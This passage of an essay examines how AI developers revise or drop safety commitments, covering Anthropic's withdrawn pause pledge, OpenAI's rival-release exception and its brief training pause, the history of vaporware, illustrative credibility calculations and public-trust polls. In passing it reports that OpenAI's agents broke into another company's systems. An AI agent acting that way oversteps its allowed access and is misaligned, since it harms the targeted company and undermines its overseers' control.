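| A rival is reckless | No excuse, short of an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards | Anthropic may go ahead if it explains its reasoning in a public report |
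| The public sees a change to the policy | Before it takes effect | Before it takes effect | On or before the day it takes effect |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay a very capable model in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and this promise lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe. Outsiders will usually know even less about these competitors than Anthropic, which concedes that it often won't know enough to tell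 whether either situation applies.

In version 3.0, Anthropic added some promises that are much easier to check. It will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, so anyone can see whether one is late. It will also publish a list of safety goals and grade its own progress, though it says these are "not hard commitments". Publishing a risk report on time doesn't oblige the company to stop, even if the report describes a serious danger.

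### The case for the change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). His remark about the "enormous" pressure to find models harmless concerned the policy's upper levels, where most people understood that Anthropic would have to protect its models from government-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have that protection ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. He thought that if the company's own testers declared that a model had reached those levels, they could do the company enormous harm with little benefit to the public.

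This is a good argument, because outsiders can see when a company drops a rule but would probably never learn that it had interpreted a borderline result in its own favour. But the pressure came from combining a severe penalty with self-assessment. Anthropic mostly removed the penalty, when it could instead have let an independent body judge the results. Version 3.0 requires outside review only if a report covers extremely capable models and leaves out information a reader would need to assess the risk, although Anthropic says it is working towards more.

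Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Gallagher. In version 3.0, Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace. Whether that is right depends on how far ahead the careful developer is, and on whether others would follow its example or take advantage of it. Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind would see a pause as an opportunity.

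Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and had considered and rejected this excuse. Its view of governments changed more. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped the world would clearly see the dangers by the time models reached the higher levels, and that governments would then help with safeguards no company could manage alone. This didn't happen. Tests of biological knowledge, for example, could no longer show that the risk was low, but they couldn't show that it was high either, which made it hard to persuade anyone to act. US politics had also turned towards competitiveness and growth.

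Karnofsky called the poor outlook for regulation "not a very recent update", but said Anthropic acted when it did because the old rules were distorting its safety work every day. He also thought that waiting until the last possible moment to change them would send a much worse signal, and that this moment could come "relatively soon".

He acknowledged that governments might decide companies' statements about safety are "just cheap talk", since companies recommend measures they don't plan to take alone. Or governments might decide that safety can't be left to companies. He considered both conclusions mostly true.

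### The case against it

Critics replied that a promise is worth something only if it holds when keeping it is hard. Readers debated this at length in the comments on Karnofsky's essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, an online forum. One wrote that if Anthropic could change the commitment at any time, it had never committed to pausing: "That's not how commitments work." The same commenter said that Anthropic employees had described the policy more than a dozen times as binding the company to a mast. The image comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can't free himself when he hears the Sirens.

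Ordinarily, only the person who received a promise can release the person who made it, but a company can usually rewrite its own policy. Anthropic had introduced its framework as a "public commitment" that would also evolve, so people could read it as either binding or revisable. Karnofsky argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but he accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Like the critics, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes the earlier versions as committing Anthropic to pause.

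How much people relied on the promise is harder to establish. Another commenter wrote that many people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this but had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom. The first commenter guessed that around 60 percent of the talent and money in AI safety had moved into plans built on conditional commitments like Anthropic's. Others in the discussion thought this was an exaggeration.

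In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asks to what extent Anthropic broke its promises or benefited from people's reliance on them. If someone took a job at Anthropic because of the pause commitment, the company has already benefited. This is a bit like Levy's firm, which keeps the customers it won with a false date. A company can benefit from a promise it later withdraws even if it made the promise sincerely.

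On the evidence so far, Anthropic revised its commitment to pause without breaking it. A company breaks a conditional commitment if the condition is met while the rule is in force and the company doesn't act. Anthropic came closer to breaking what it had said about future revisions. In 2023 it told people to expect mostly small changes, and the only substantial loosening it described was for an emergency. Those were expectations, not guarantees, but a reader who planned around them had good reason to feel misled.

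Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", as Gallagher reports. Building the most advanced models takes huge amounts of money and computing power, and they argued that the investors and suppliers who provide these will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. Even a company that begins with good intentions therefore comes under pressure to put profit first.

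Their prediction was largely right, though "easily" is too strong. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced the third level of safeguards, which the policy required, although it wasn't certain that its models were dangerous enough to need them. It says the cost was reasonable. But it dropped the general duty to pause after concluding that it might not be able to meet the higher levels alone. So the policy did influence Anthropic, but only while the burden of following it was acceptable. Outsiders now know roughly how much burden Anthropic will accept, which they couldn't have known in 2024.

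Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, also claimed to have been right. In the discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he said he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy, and he asked for credit for having called it empty. A reader asked where he had done so beforehand. Hermle and Leicht's forecast is more useful as evidence because it is dated and includes a reason.

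### OpenAI's published exception

OpenAI says in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it may lower its safeguards in some area if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

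If OpenAI used this clause as written, it would be keeping its commitment, because it had told people in advance when the ordinary rule wouldn't apply. Anthropic had also published an exception, which narrows the difference between the companies. But Anthropic put its exception in a footnote, while OpenAI described its clause in its public announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's clause also requires its safeguards to stay ahead of the rival's, a minimum that Anthropic's exception didn't include.

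In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its rule instead of using the exception to it. Karnofsky had considered waiting until the company needed the exception, and thought this might have been reasonable. He decided against it partly because staff would have had to work with two incompatible safety plans. He also doubted that invoking the exception would alarm anyone, and feared that other developers would learn they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. Critics say developers learned this from version 3.0.

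A published exception can still remove most of a promise's value. With many companies building advanced models, one of them will probably release something dangerous eventually. If that company has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could easily have stronger ones. OpenAI's promise not to add meaningfully to the overall risk would then matter most, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has kept that promise.

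The clause was itself a revision of an earlier commitment. Before April 2025, OpenAI had said that it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). The new framework dropped the "medium" level, which OpenAI said had played no part in how it applied the framework. This makes it difficult to say how much weaker the new rule is. Safety experts disagreed about the changes, and several praised OpenAI for publishing them.

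In August 2026 OpenAI kept the kind of promise that Anthropic had dropped. It had written in 2025 that it would "halt further development" of a model with critical hacking abilities until it had suitable safeguards. It then decided that its unreleased model Astra had reached that level. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety. OpenAI called the pause "pacing", though, and eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* notes that it was far from a complete freeze.

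Karnofsky had written six months earlier that he didn't believe any leading company would pause by a significant amount because of a policy like this. OpenAI's two-week pause may not count as significant, and it is much shorter than the years he feared for Anthropic. OpenAI also had other reasons to slow down after its agents had broken into another company's systems. Still, it stopped some of its work when the condition in its written rule was met. A rule like that is probably worth having even if a company would abandon it when faced with a much longer pause.

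### Four companies on one list

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index lists Anthropic, along with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as having "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger limits. Some of the four now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The experts who graded the companies called this a "moving goalpost". The Institute advised Anthropic to reverse the change in version 3.0 and Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding".

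The key findings don't give the old and new wording for each company, so readers have to check the frameworks to judge how serious each change was. The list is also an awkward way to compare companies. Anthropic still ranked first overall, with a C+. Of the nine companies in the index, five had published fuller frameworks. Only xAI was missing from the list among those five, and its framework was so loosely worded that there was little to weaken.

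Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* includes a reply from only one company, Mistral, a French developer that wasn't among the four. Mistral, which received a failing grade, objected that the index penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models, but it didn't discuss pauses. Axios also notes that the Institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risks and that several members of its panel share those concerns. These views are a reason to check the Institute's judgements, but Anthropic's own documents confirm the central charge against Anthropic.

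According to the index, in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. All three want companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify, and none offered to go first. A company risks little by making this kind of promise, because it may never have to act on it.

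### Three imagined revisions

Suppose a developer has promised to pause if a model can design new biological weapons. It might change that rule in one of three ways:

- It announces the change two years before any of its models comes close, and explains why.
- It announces the change in the week that a model meets the condition.
- It edits the document on its website and tells nobody.

The developer does not ignore a rule that is still in force in any of these cases. But if that were the only way to break a promise, a company could avoid ever breaking one by editing the text in time. The week-of change should therefore count as a broken promise, because it lets the developer escape the one situation the promise was for. The early change is a revision. The silent change is at least a breach of trust, because people go on relying on a rule that no longer exists. It becomes a broken promise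 if the condition is then met.

An outsider also wants to know how far to trust the developer's next promise. In a simple model, a developer is either principled or opportunistic. A principled developer drops a promise only when it has come to believe the promise was a mistake, while an opportunistic one drops any promise that becomes expensive to keep. Outsiders initially think the two kinds are equally likely. The percentages below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

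| Revision | Chance that a principled developer makes it | Chance that an opportunistic developer makes it | Belief afterwards that the developer is opportunistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two years early | 30% | 40% | 57% |
| The week the condition is met | 3% | 45% | 94% |
| Silent, but discovered | 1% | 10% | 91% |

If a developer revises a commitment well before it comes due, outsiders should think only slightly worse of the developer and treat its next promise as a fair description of its present plans, which it may change with some warning. If it revises the commitment in the week it comes due, they should assume that the next promise will fail when it is most needed, even if the developer keeps it in easier times. If it revises the commitment without announcing the change, they can't even assume that the promise they read last month still stands, so they need to save a copy.

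If people forgive early revisions, an opportunistic developer that expects a promise to become burdensome should drop it early. If 80 percent of opportunistic developers did this, an early revision would raise outsiders' suspicion from 50 to 73 percent. Karnofsky's point that a last-minute change looks worse is sensible, but it would appeal to a cynical company as much as to an honest one.

A developer can also have an innocent reason for a late change. A rival might release a dangerous model that same week, so that pausing would no longer protect anyone. A published exception helps here because the developer can cite wording it wrote before knowing it would be needed. OpenAI had no such wording to cite in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

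Anthropic publishes the changes it makes to its policy, including those in version 3.0. The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records four more revisions between April and July, and the company's website has marked-up copies of several versions showing what changed.

Anthropic says it changed the policy before reaching the higher levels, but outsiders couldn't easily judge this because only Anthropic knew how capable its unreleased models were. Six weeks after the change, it announced Mythos. The old policy had set no fixed threshold for hacking, so the ability that made Mythos famous wouldn't by itself have triggered a pause. Even so, such a striking model was evidently not far off when Anthropic withdrew the rule. Version 3.0 of the policy took effect the day Anthropic published it. Outsiders would have had less reason for suspicion if Anthropic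 had kept applying the old rule to any model it was already training.

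## What a failed announcement costs its maker

Anthropic's sales grew very quickly in the months after it withdrew its promise to pause. Sales figures alone can't show whether failed announcements reduce trust in their makers, though this growth seems to count against the idea. A company can lose credibility long before it loses any money, and a failed announcement can also hurt sales even when people still believe everything the company says.

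### Credibility cost and the other costs of being late

To measure what a company loses when people believe it less, a researcher would compare how people respond to its next announcement with how they would have responded if the last one had come true. The difference might appear in how likely they think the company is to meet the new date, how many of them wait for the product, or how large a discount the company has to offer to make them wait.

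Announcing a product early can also cost a company sales because customers believe the announcement. Osborne Computer lost sales this way when it announced its next machine too soon. If customers had expected vaporware, they would have kept buying the old machine. *New Product Preannouncement*, a general analysis of when early announcements pay, offers an explanation of this "Osborne effect": an announcement can make a lower-quality product already on sale so much less attractive that future profits don't make up for the loss.

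Legal costs are separate from lost trust. Apple agreed to pay $250 million over Siri, and several states have sued OpenAI, which may have to pay damages. A company can lose money in court even if its customers still trust it, and it may never be sued if nobody believed its promises enough to rely on them.

### How far one missed date should change people's minds

The following numbers are invented to illustrate how belief changes. Suppose 80 percent of firms are honest, meaning they believe the dates they give, and the other 20 percent are bluffing. Honest firms still miss 30 percent of their dates, and bluffers miss 80 percent.

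Out of 100 firms, 24 of the 80 honest ones and 16 of the 20 bluffers will miss their first date. A customer who knows only that a firm missed its date should therefore put the chance that it is honest at 24 in 40, or 60 percent. If all 40 announce something else, about 7 honest firms and 13 bluffers will miss again, so a firm with two misses has a 36 percent chance of being honest.

Customers mostly care whether the next product will arrive on time, and the probability of that changes less. Before any misses, they should expect a firm to meet its date 60 percent of the time. That falls to 50 percent after one miss and 38 percent after two.

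The result depends heavily on how often honest firms are late:

| Dates missed so far | Chance the firm is honest, if honest firms miss 5% of dates | If they miss 30% | If they miss 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| One | 20% | 60% | 75% |
| Two | 2% | 36% | 69% |

A single missed date is enough to identify a probable bluffer if honest firms are nearly always on time. When honest firms usually run late, a bluffer can miss two dates and still look much like everyone else, and it can give the same excuse, that software is difficult. This fits Dan Fylstra's explanation of why people forgave Microsoft for the Windows delay. An honest company that sets realistic dates therefore makes bluffing riskier for other companies, although it gets only part of the benefit.

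The example treats each miss as separate evidence, which is fair for misses on different products but not for repeated misses on the same one. A single badly planned project can miss four dates in a row, as Windows did. Customers should give those four misses more weight than one miss, but much less than four unrelated ones.

### What happened to late software companies

INSEAD Knowledge's *Should you preannounce your innovation* describes research as nearly unanimous that companies should avoid missing announced release dates. But in one of the few studies to ask software customers about this, *Software Preannouncements and Their Impact on Customers' Perceptions and Vendor Reputation*, Hoxmeier (2000) surveyed database administrators about their database software vendor and found that a vendor's reputation was more strongly correlated with delivering the promised functions than with delivering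 on time. Hoxmeier concluded that vendors could use release dates as a competitive weapon with little concern for customers' reactions, as long as the software eventually did what they had promised and had few errors.

This goes a little further than the evidence. The correlation with lateness was weaker, but it could still be real. The same administrators also rated the vendor's reputation and its record on promises, and someone who likes a vendor may remember its record generously. Customers who had already left a vendor over late releases would presumably have answered about their new one. Even so, the finding makes sense, because a delay ends when the software arrives, while a database administrator has to live with a missing function for years.

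If AI customers think the same way, exaggerating what a product can do would hurt a developer more than shipping it late, at least once people can use the product. Apple would then lose more if the new Siri can't do what the commercials showed than it lost by releasing it 22 months late.

Research on share prices seems to contradict Hoxmeier, because investors punish companies for delays. *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* (Hendricks and Singhal, 1997) examined 101 firms that announced a delay and found that the announcement reduced a firm's market value by an average of 5.25 percent, or $119.3 million in 1991 dollars.

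They used an event study, a method for separating the effect of a piece of news from the ordinary movement of the market. Chen, Chung and colleagues (2007), in *Intra-Industry Effects of Delayed New Product Introductions*, used the same method on a larger sample and give the formula:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return).

Here a and b describe how a company's shares usually move with the market. The researchers estimated them from the period 200 to 60 days before the announcement, then added up the abnormal returns for the announcement day and the day before.

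Chen and colleagues collected 324 delay announcements from *The Wall Street Journal* between 1989 and 1997. The companies lost 11.4 percent of their value on average, about twice as much as in the earlier study. But the median loss was only about 4 percent, so a few very large losses account for much of the average. The drug company Centocor, for example, lost 41 percent in a day in 1992 after US regulators said it didn't have enough data for approval. Drug makers account for more than a quarter of the announcements, and packaged software for just 18.

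Lost trust may account for very little of this loss. A late product earns its profits later, costs more to develop and gives rivals time to take customers. Singhal points out in an article from Georgia Tech that a late drug has less time on the market before its patent runs out. Investors could fully believe a company's new schedule and still pay less for its shares. *The Effect of Product Introduction Delays on Operating Performance* followed 450 companies and found that their return on assets, a measure of profitability, fell by a median of about 3 percent over three years, but this fall could likewise have little to do with trust. Companies that are already in trouble may also be more likely to ship late.

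So Hoxmeier and the share-price studies can both be right. Lateness is expensive even if customers think no worse of the company afterwards.

According to Chen and colleagues, Hendricks and Singhal found some evidence that companies lost less market value if they estimated how long the delay would last. This may mean that investors still believed the companies' estimates. However, a company that can estimate its delay probably has a smaller problem than one that can't.

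In *New Product Preannouncements and Shareholder Value: Don't Make Promises You Can't Keep*, Sorescu, Shankar and Kushwaha (2006) measured returns from the original announcement instead of the delay. They grouped the shares of companies that had recently made an announcement into calendar-time portfolios and tracked each group's performance over the following months, which gave investors time to see whether a company delivered. But returns over many months also depend on how well the product sells, so this method doesn't isolate credibility either.

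### Who bears the cost, and how long it lasts

In 1990 seven software makers, including Ashton-Tate, Hewlett-Packard and Sybase, formed a council and published a report condemning vaporware because they felt it had hurt the whole industry's credibility. Ashton-Tate had delayed its own database program, dBase IV, so it was not a neutral judge. Still, companies don't usually say publicly that customers distrust their industry unless they are worried about it.

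Chen and colleagues found that a delay at one company tends to hurt its rivals, whose shares fell by 0.28 percent on average. That loss is tiny for each rival, but there are many of them. At 1989 prices, each delay cost the company responsible about $122 million and its rivals about $179 million in total. The late company therefore bore only about 40 percent of the combined loss.

The $179 million figure is much less certain than it looks, because it comes from multiplying a very small average by the value of whole industries. It also doesn't show that investors doubted the rivals' honesty. When Centocor's drug ran into trouble, for example, other companies with similar drugs could expect trouble from the same regulators. Sometimes a rival gains, as Intel did in 1995, when its shares rose about 3 percent after AMD delayed a competing chip.

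If credibility works the same way, a careless company makes other companies' announcements less believable as well as its own, and has too little reason to be careful. In the illustration above, this would happen if customers who saw one firm miss its date became less sure that any firm is honest.

A company can also recover its own credibility. In the 1980s the game developer Westwood Studios was known for finishing late. By 1993 its record had improved so much that publishers would assure the magazine *Computer Gaming World* that a game would be on time because Westwood was making it. In the illustration, a firm that has missed two dates has a 36 percent chance of being honest. That rises to 66 percent after it meets one date and 87 percent after it meets a second, which is higher than where it started. Meeting a date is strong evidence against bluffing because bluffers so rarely do it.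 Publishers had good reason to track Westwood's record because they were paying for the games. A developer whose customers don't keep track would have less to gain from improving.

Microsoft grew quickly even though it released Windows late, which is evidence that vaporware can go unpunished. It went public in March 1986, four months after releasing Windows 1.0, and its yearly revenue rose from about $200 million then to over $1 billion in 1990. But much of that money came from MS-DOS, the operating system that PC makers installed on most of their machines, and they needed it whether or not they believed Steve Ballmer's release dates for Windows. Windows itself didn't become popular until version 3.0 in 1990, and nobody knows how it would have sold if the first version had come out on time.

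Microsoft's growth therefore shows that a company selling something people need can survive a good deal of disbelief, but it doesn't prove that customers kept believing Microsoft. Hoxmeier found no correlation between administrators' dependence on a vendor and their opinion of its reputation and credibility, so dependence may keep people buying from a vendor without making them trust it more.

### Public trust in AI companies

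AI developers missed several well-known deadlines between August 2024 and February 2026. Apple postponed the new Siri, OpenAI failed to deliver Media Manager, and xAI was six months late with its safety framework. Yet public confidence in the industry hardly changed. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 59 percent of US adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in August 2024.

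Over the same period, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33 to 49 percent, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Pew had changed the question from whether people had ever used a chatbot to whether they ever use one, which if anything makes the increase look smaller. Since 49 percent of adults use chatbots and 59 percent have little confidence in the companies, a total of 108 percent, at least 8 percent must be in both groups. The true overlap is probably much larger.

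Pew also asked people who don't use chatbots why they don't. Sixty percent said a lack of interest was a major reason, 54 percent named worries about personal information, and 45 percent didn't trust chatbots to be accurate. Broken promises weren't among the five reasons Pew offered, so the survey didn't measure whether they kept anyone away.

Other pollsters found that trust had fallen. Gallup reports a decline in trust in businesses to use AI responsibly. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026*, the share of Americans who do not trust AI at all rose from 27 percent in August 2025 to 36 percent in May 2026. Gallup's question covers any business that uses AI, including a bank or a supermarket, while Morning Consult's is about the technology.

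Opinion of AI can also improve quickly. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46 percent of Americans viewed AI favourably in early October, up from 42 percent a month before. The wording of the question also affects the results. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered, though in every survey more people were negative about AI than positive.

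The timing doesn't point to broken promises as the main cause of this unease. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023. The share has stayed within two points of that since, and was 52 percent again in June 2026. Nearly all of the rise came in the year after ChatGPT appeared, when developers were only starting to make the safety commitments they have since weakened or failed to keep.

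Distrust of AI companies can be a sign that people believe their announcements. According to Axios (2026), AI executives' predictions of job losses are adding to the public's fears. Someone who thought those predictions were vaporware would have no reason to worry about them. A person may therefore tell a pollster that AI companies are irresponsible while fully believing their capability claims. None of these surveys measured whether people would believe the next announcement, so they don't show whether the companies have lost credibility.

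### Ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic

Polls about particular companies address the question more directly, because companies' records differ. The Axios Harris Poll ranks the reputations of the 100 most visible companies in the United States. OpenAI came 68th in 2024, with a score of 71.8, according to Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024). It was 68th again in 2026, although it had since missed its dates for Media Manager, its downloadable model and adult mode.

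OpenAI's rank did not change, but opinion of the company became more divided by party. In 2024 Republicans rated OpenAI one point higher than Democrats did, and by 2026 the gap was 12 points. Missed release dates should disappoint people in both parties about equally, so politics seems a much more likely cause of the wider gap. The rank also depends on which other companies are on the list and how they are doing.

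Anthropic came 15th in the 2026 rankings. According to the method that Axios (2026) published with them, Harris collected the ratings between 13 February and 3 March, around the time that Anthropic dropped its general duty to pause. The ranking doesn't show whether the public minded, because Anthropic was on the list for the first time and has no earlier score to compare (The Washington Times, 2026). Anthropic was also in the news for refusing to lift safeguards that stopped the US government from using its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Many more people probably heard about that dispute than about a revised policy document, and it made Anthropic look like a company that keeps its word even when doing so hurts it.

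Harris asked people to rate only companies they knew at least somewhat. This matters for Anthropic because only 6 percent of adults used its chatbot, Claude, that February. In a poll of young people that TechSpot reported, 24 percent trusted Anthropic's Dario Amodei and 31 percent trusted OpenAI's Sam Altman, though Harris ranked Anthropic above OpenAI. Amodei may have scored lower because he is less famous, since people seldom say they trust someone they have never heard of.

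### Customers, staff, investors and governments

Anthropic's paying customers have not visibly punished it. Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*, reports that the company took in more between July and September 2026 than the $16.3 billion it made in the whole first half of the year. Third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier. Growth slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. But growth was fastest in the quarter right after the policy change, which would be unexpected if customers were leaving because of it.

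These figures show only that customers did not leave en masse. Anthropic released much better models in those months, and businesses were buying more AI from developers generally. It might have sold still more if it had kept its promise. It might also have sold less, because a business that depends on Claude could see a promise to stop development as a risk to its own plans and welcome its removal. People also buy from companies they dislike. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most Britons had a negative opinion of AI firms, but that tobacco and gambling firms, which still have plenty of customers, were far more unpopular.

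Staff are better placed than customers to notice a broken safety commitment, and some have more reason to care. After OpenAI failed to give its Superalignment team the computing power it wanted, both of the team's leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, soon joined Anthropic, so OpenAI lost a senior safety researcher to a rival. But Leike also disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about broader priorities, so he might have left even if the team had received the 20 percent of computing power it was promised. A better test would be whether a developer has to offer safety researchers higher pay after breaking a promise to them, but only recruiters and developers could easily find that out.

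Hendricks and Singhal's methods are hard to apply to investors in the biggest independent developers. Anthropic's shares weren't publicly traded when it changed its policy in February 2026, so there was no daily share price to study. Apple is publicly traded, and a researcher could run an event study on the day in March 2025 when it postponed its Siri upgrade. That would still measure the whole cost of the delay, and with only one company it would be hard to separate the effect from that of other news that day.

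President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to lift its safeguards. Anthropic thus lost government business in the same season that it dropped its pause rule, but the reason was that it kept a different safety restriction, not that it broke a promise, as the argument from vaporware would predict. Holden Karnofsky worries that governments might come to treat all companies' safety statements as empty talk. That would be a real loss of credibility, and it would hurt careful and careless developers alike, as did the damage described in the software council's complaint.

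### A study that could isolate the cost

None of these polls, rankings or sales figures isolates the effect of broken announcements. Accidents, fear for jobs and party politics also affected opinion during the same months, and better products affected sales. Hoxmeier came closest for software by asking directly about kept promises, but that survey compared customers of different vendors at one point in time and did not track what happened after a vendor broke a promise.

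A survey experiment could do better. Researchers would recruit people who choose AI tools for their employers and show each of them the record of an invented developer. The records would be identical except for one item, which the researchers would assign at random:

- The developer released its last model on time.
- It released the model five months late.
- It cancelled the model.
- It promised to run a safety test before release, and ran it.
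- It promised the same test and skipped it.

Everyone would then read two new announcements from the developer, a release date and a safety commitment, and say how likely the developer was to keep each one. They would also choose between waiting for the new model and buying a rival's today. Because the records would be assigned at random, differences between the groups couldn't come from politics or fear for jobs.

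Customers who learn that a developer skipped a test may doubt its next safety commitment but still believe its release dates, so asking about both matters.

If answers on a scale from 0 to 100 typically vary by about 25 points, roughly 390 people in each group would give researchers an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of five points. A study with five groups would need only about 2,000 people.

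The main weakness is that the researchers tell participants about the broken promise, while most real customers never hear of one. They should also ask a representative sample whether they know about real cases, such as the disbanding of OpenAI's Superalignment team. Suppose a skipped test lowers belief by 10 points among people who know about it, but only one customer in twenty does. The average loss across all customers is then half a point, which a developer could easily ignore.

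Researchers could check the result outside a survey by collecting forecasts about real announcements. They would ask the same forecasters how likely several developers were to meet their next dates, before and after one of them missed a date. If confidence in that developer fell by 15 points and confidence in the others fell by 5, the missed date would account for about 10 points of the drop. The 5-point fall might come from unrelated news, or the missed date might have lowered confidence in the other developers too. Researchers would need to compare several such episodes to tell which. AI developers announce enough products to make this feasible within a few years. Safety commitments would take much longer to study because developers make fewer of them and outsiders seldom learn exactly when a developer has broken one.

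## Tracking promises and checking claims in the press

A broken promise can reduce trust in a company only if people hear about it. Few customers will save a company's announcements and check them a year later, so it helps if someone else does this and publishes the results. Computer journalists began tracking late software this way in 1985, and several groups now track AI safety commitments.

### Alsop's list and Wired's

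Stewart Alsop published his Vaporlist every month in *P.C. Letter*, a computer industry newsletter. He listed products that he thought companies had announced too early and how many months late each was. In January 1988 these included an optical disk drive from Verbatim (30 months), WordPerfect for the Macintosh (12 months) and IBM's OS/2 1.1 operating system (nine months). For each product he needed only the promised release date and, if it had been released, the actual date.

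Alsop hoped the list would discourage early announcements. He told Time that consumers often couldn't tell "what is being sold and what is just being talked about". His Golden Vaporware award for Windows was more a party joke than a rebuke.

*Wired* magazine started a yearly vaporware list in 1997 and was still publishing it for 2010. *Wired* called the listed products "winners" in its headlines, so the list resembled a mock awards ceremony more than a record of release dates. Duke Nukem Forever became the best-known winner, but its developer, 3D Realms, kept delaying the game.

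Companies noticed that people were keeping lists. When Lotus released its Notes program in 1989, it announced that "Notes is coming off the vaporware list". Another software publisher, Ansa, had stopped discussing products before shipping them to dealers, though Time didn't connect this with Alsop. The policy would also have kept Ansa off any list of late products.

There is little sign that the lists worked for the industry as a whole. A writer in *Network World* complained of a "vaporware epidemic" in 1989, four years after Alsop began his list, and Prentice and Langmore still considered vaporware endemic in 1994. In 1995 Alsop proposed that companies give up early public announcements and brief important customers in confidence. He probably would not have proposed this if his list had solved the problem, though delays might have been worse without it.

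A researcher could still test whether being on Alsop's list reduced a company's later delays. The Computer History Museum's *PC Letter* collection covers 1985 to 1991 with few gaps, which would allow a comparison of each company's delays before and after Alsop first listed it. The study would also need similar late products that Alsop overlooked, because a company is listed after an unusually bad delay, and its next product will probably be less late whether or not anyone embarrassed it.

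### Trackers of AI safety commitments

The nearest AI equivalent of Alsop's list is the Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker, which covers the 16 companies that promised in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. The Midas Project (2025) announced its results nine days after the deadline of 10 February 2025. Ten companies had not publicly fulfilled the whole promise. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

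The deadline made it easy to see which companies had published nothing. The grades are harder to interpret because they also reflect how good the Midas Project thought each policy was. A company that published a weak policy on time could get a poor grade for a promise it had arguably kept.

The Midas Project also runs Watchtower, a website that records changes to companies' safety policies and what the group considers violations of them. It has entries on the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex, Deep Think and Grok Code Fast 1. Alsop could settle an entry by checking whether a product had shipped, but many Watchtower entries depend on how a company's words are interpreted.

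Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch by himself, without funding. He listed actions that would make AI development safer and scored companies on public evidence that they were taking those actions. He listed the companies' commitments on a separate page, which did not affect the scores. In a post announcing that page, AI Lab Watch recommended that companies distinguish their plans from binding commitments and show that they are doing what they announce.

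Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025. Five months later Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause, so a list from the previous summer would have badly misled anyone still relying on it.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader than any of these. For the summer 2026 edition, the Institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, mostly from public documents. It also sent them a survey of 35 questions, which five answered. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains:

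- **Risk assessment:** how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders take part.
- **Current harms:** how its models score on safety tests, and its record on privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- **Safety frameworks:** how well its published rules identify and control risks.
- **Existential safety:** whether it has a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
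- **Governance and accountability:** its legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- **Information sharing:** what it discloses, which voluntary schemes it joins, and how it approaches regulation.

Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, graded the companies from A to F. Each expert graded only domains within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

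| Company | Overall | Score (A = 4.0) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
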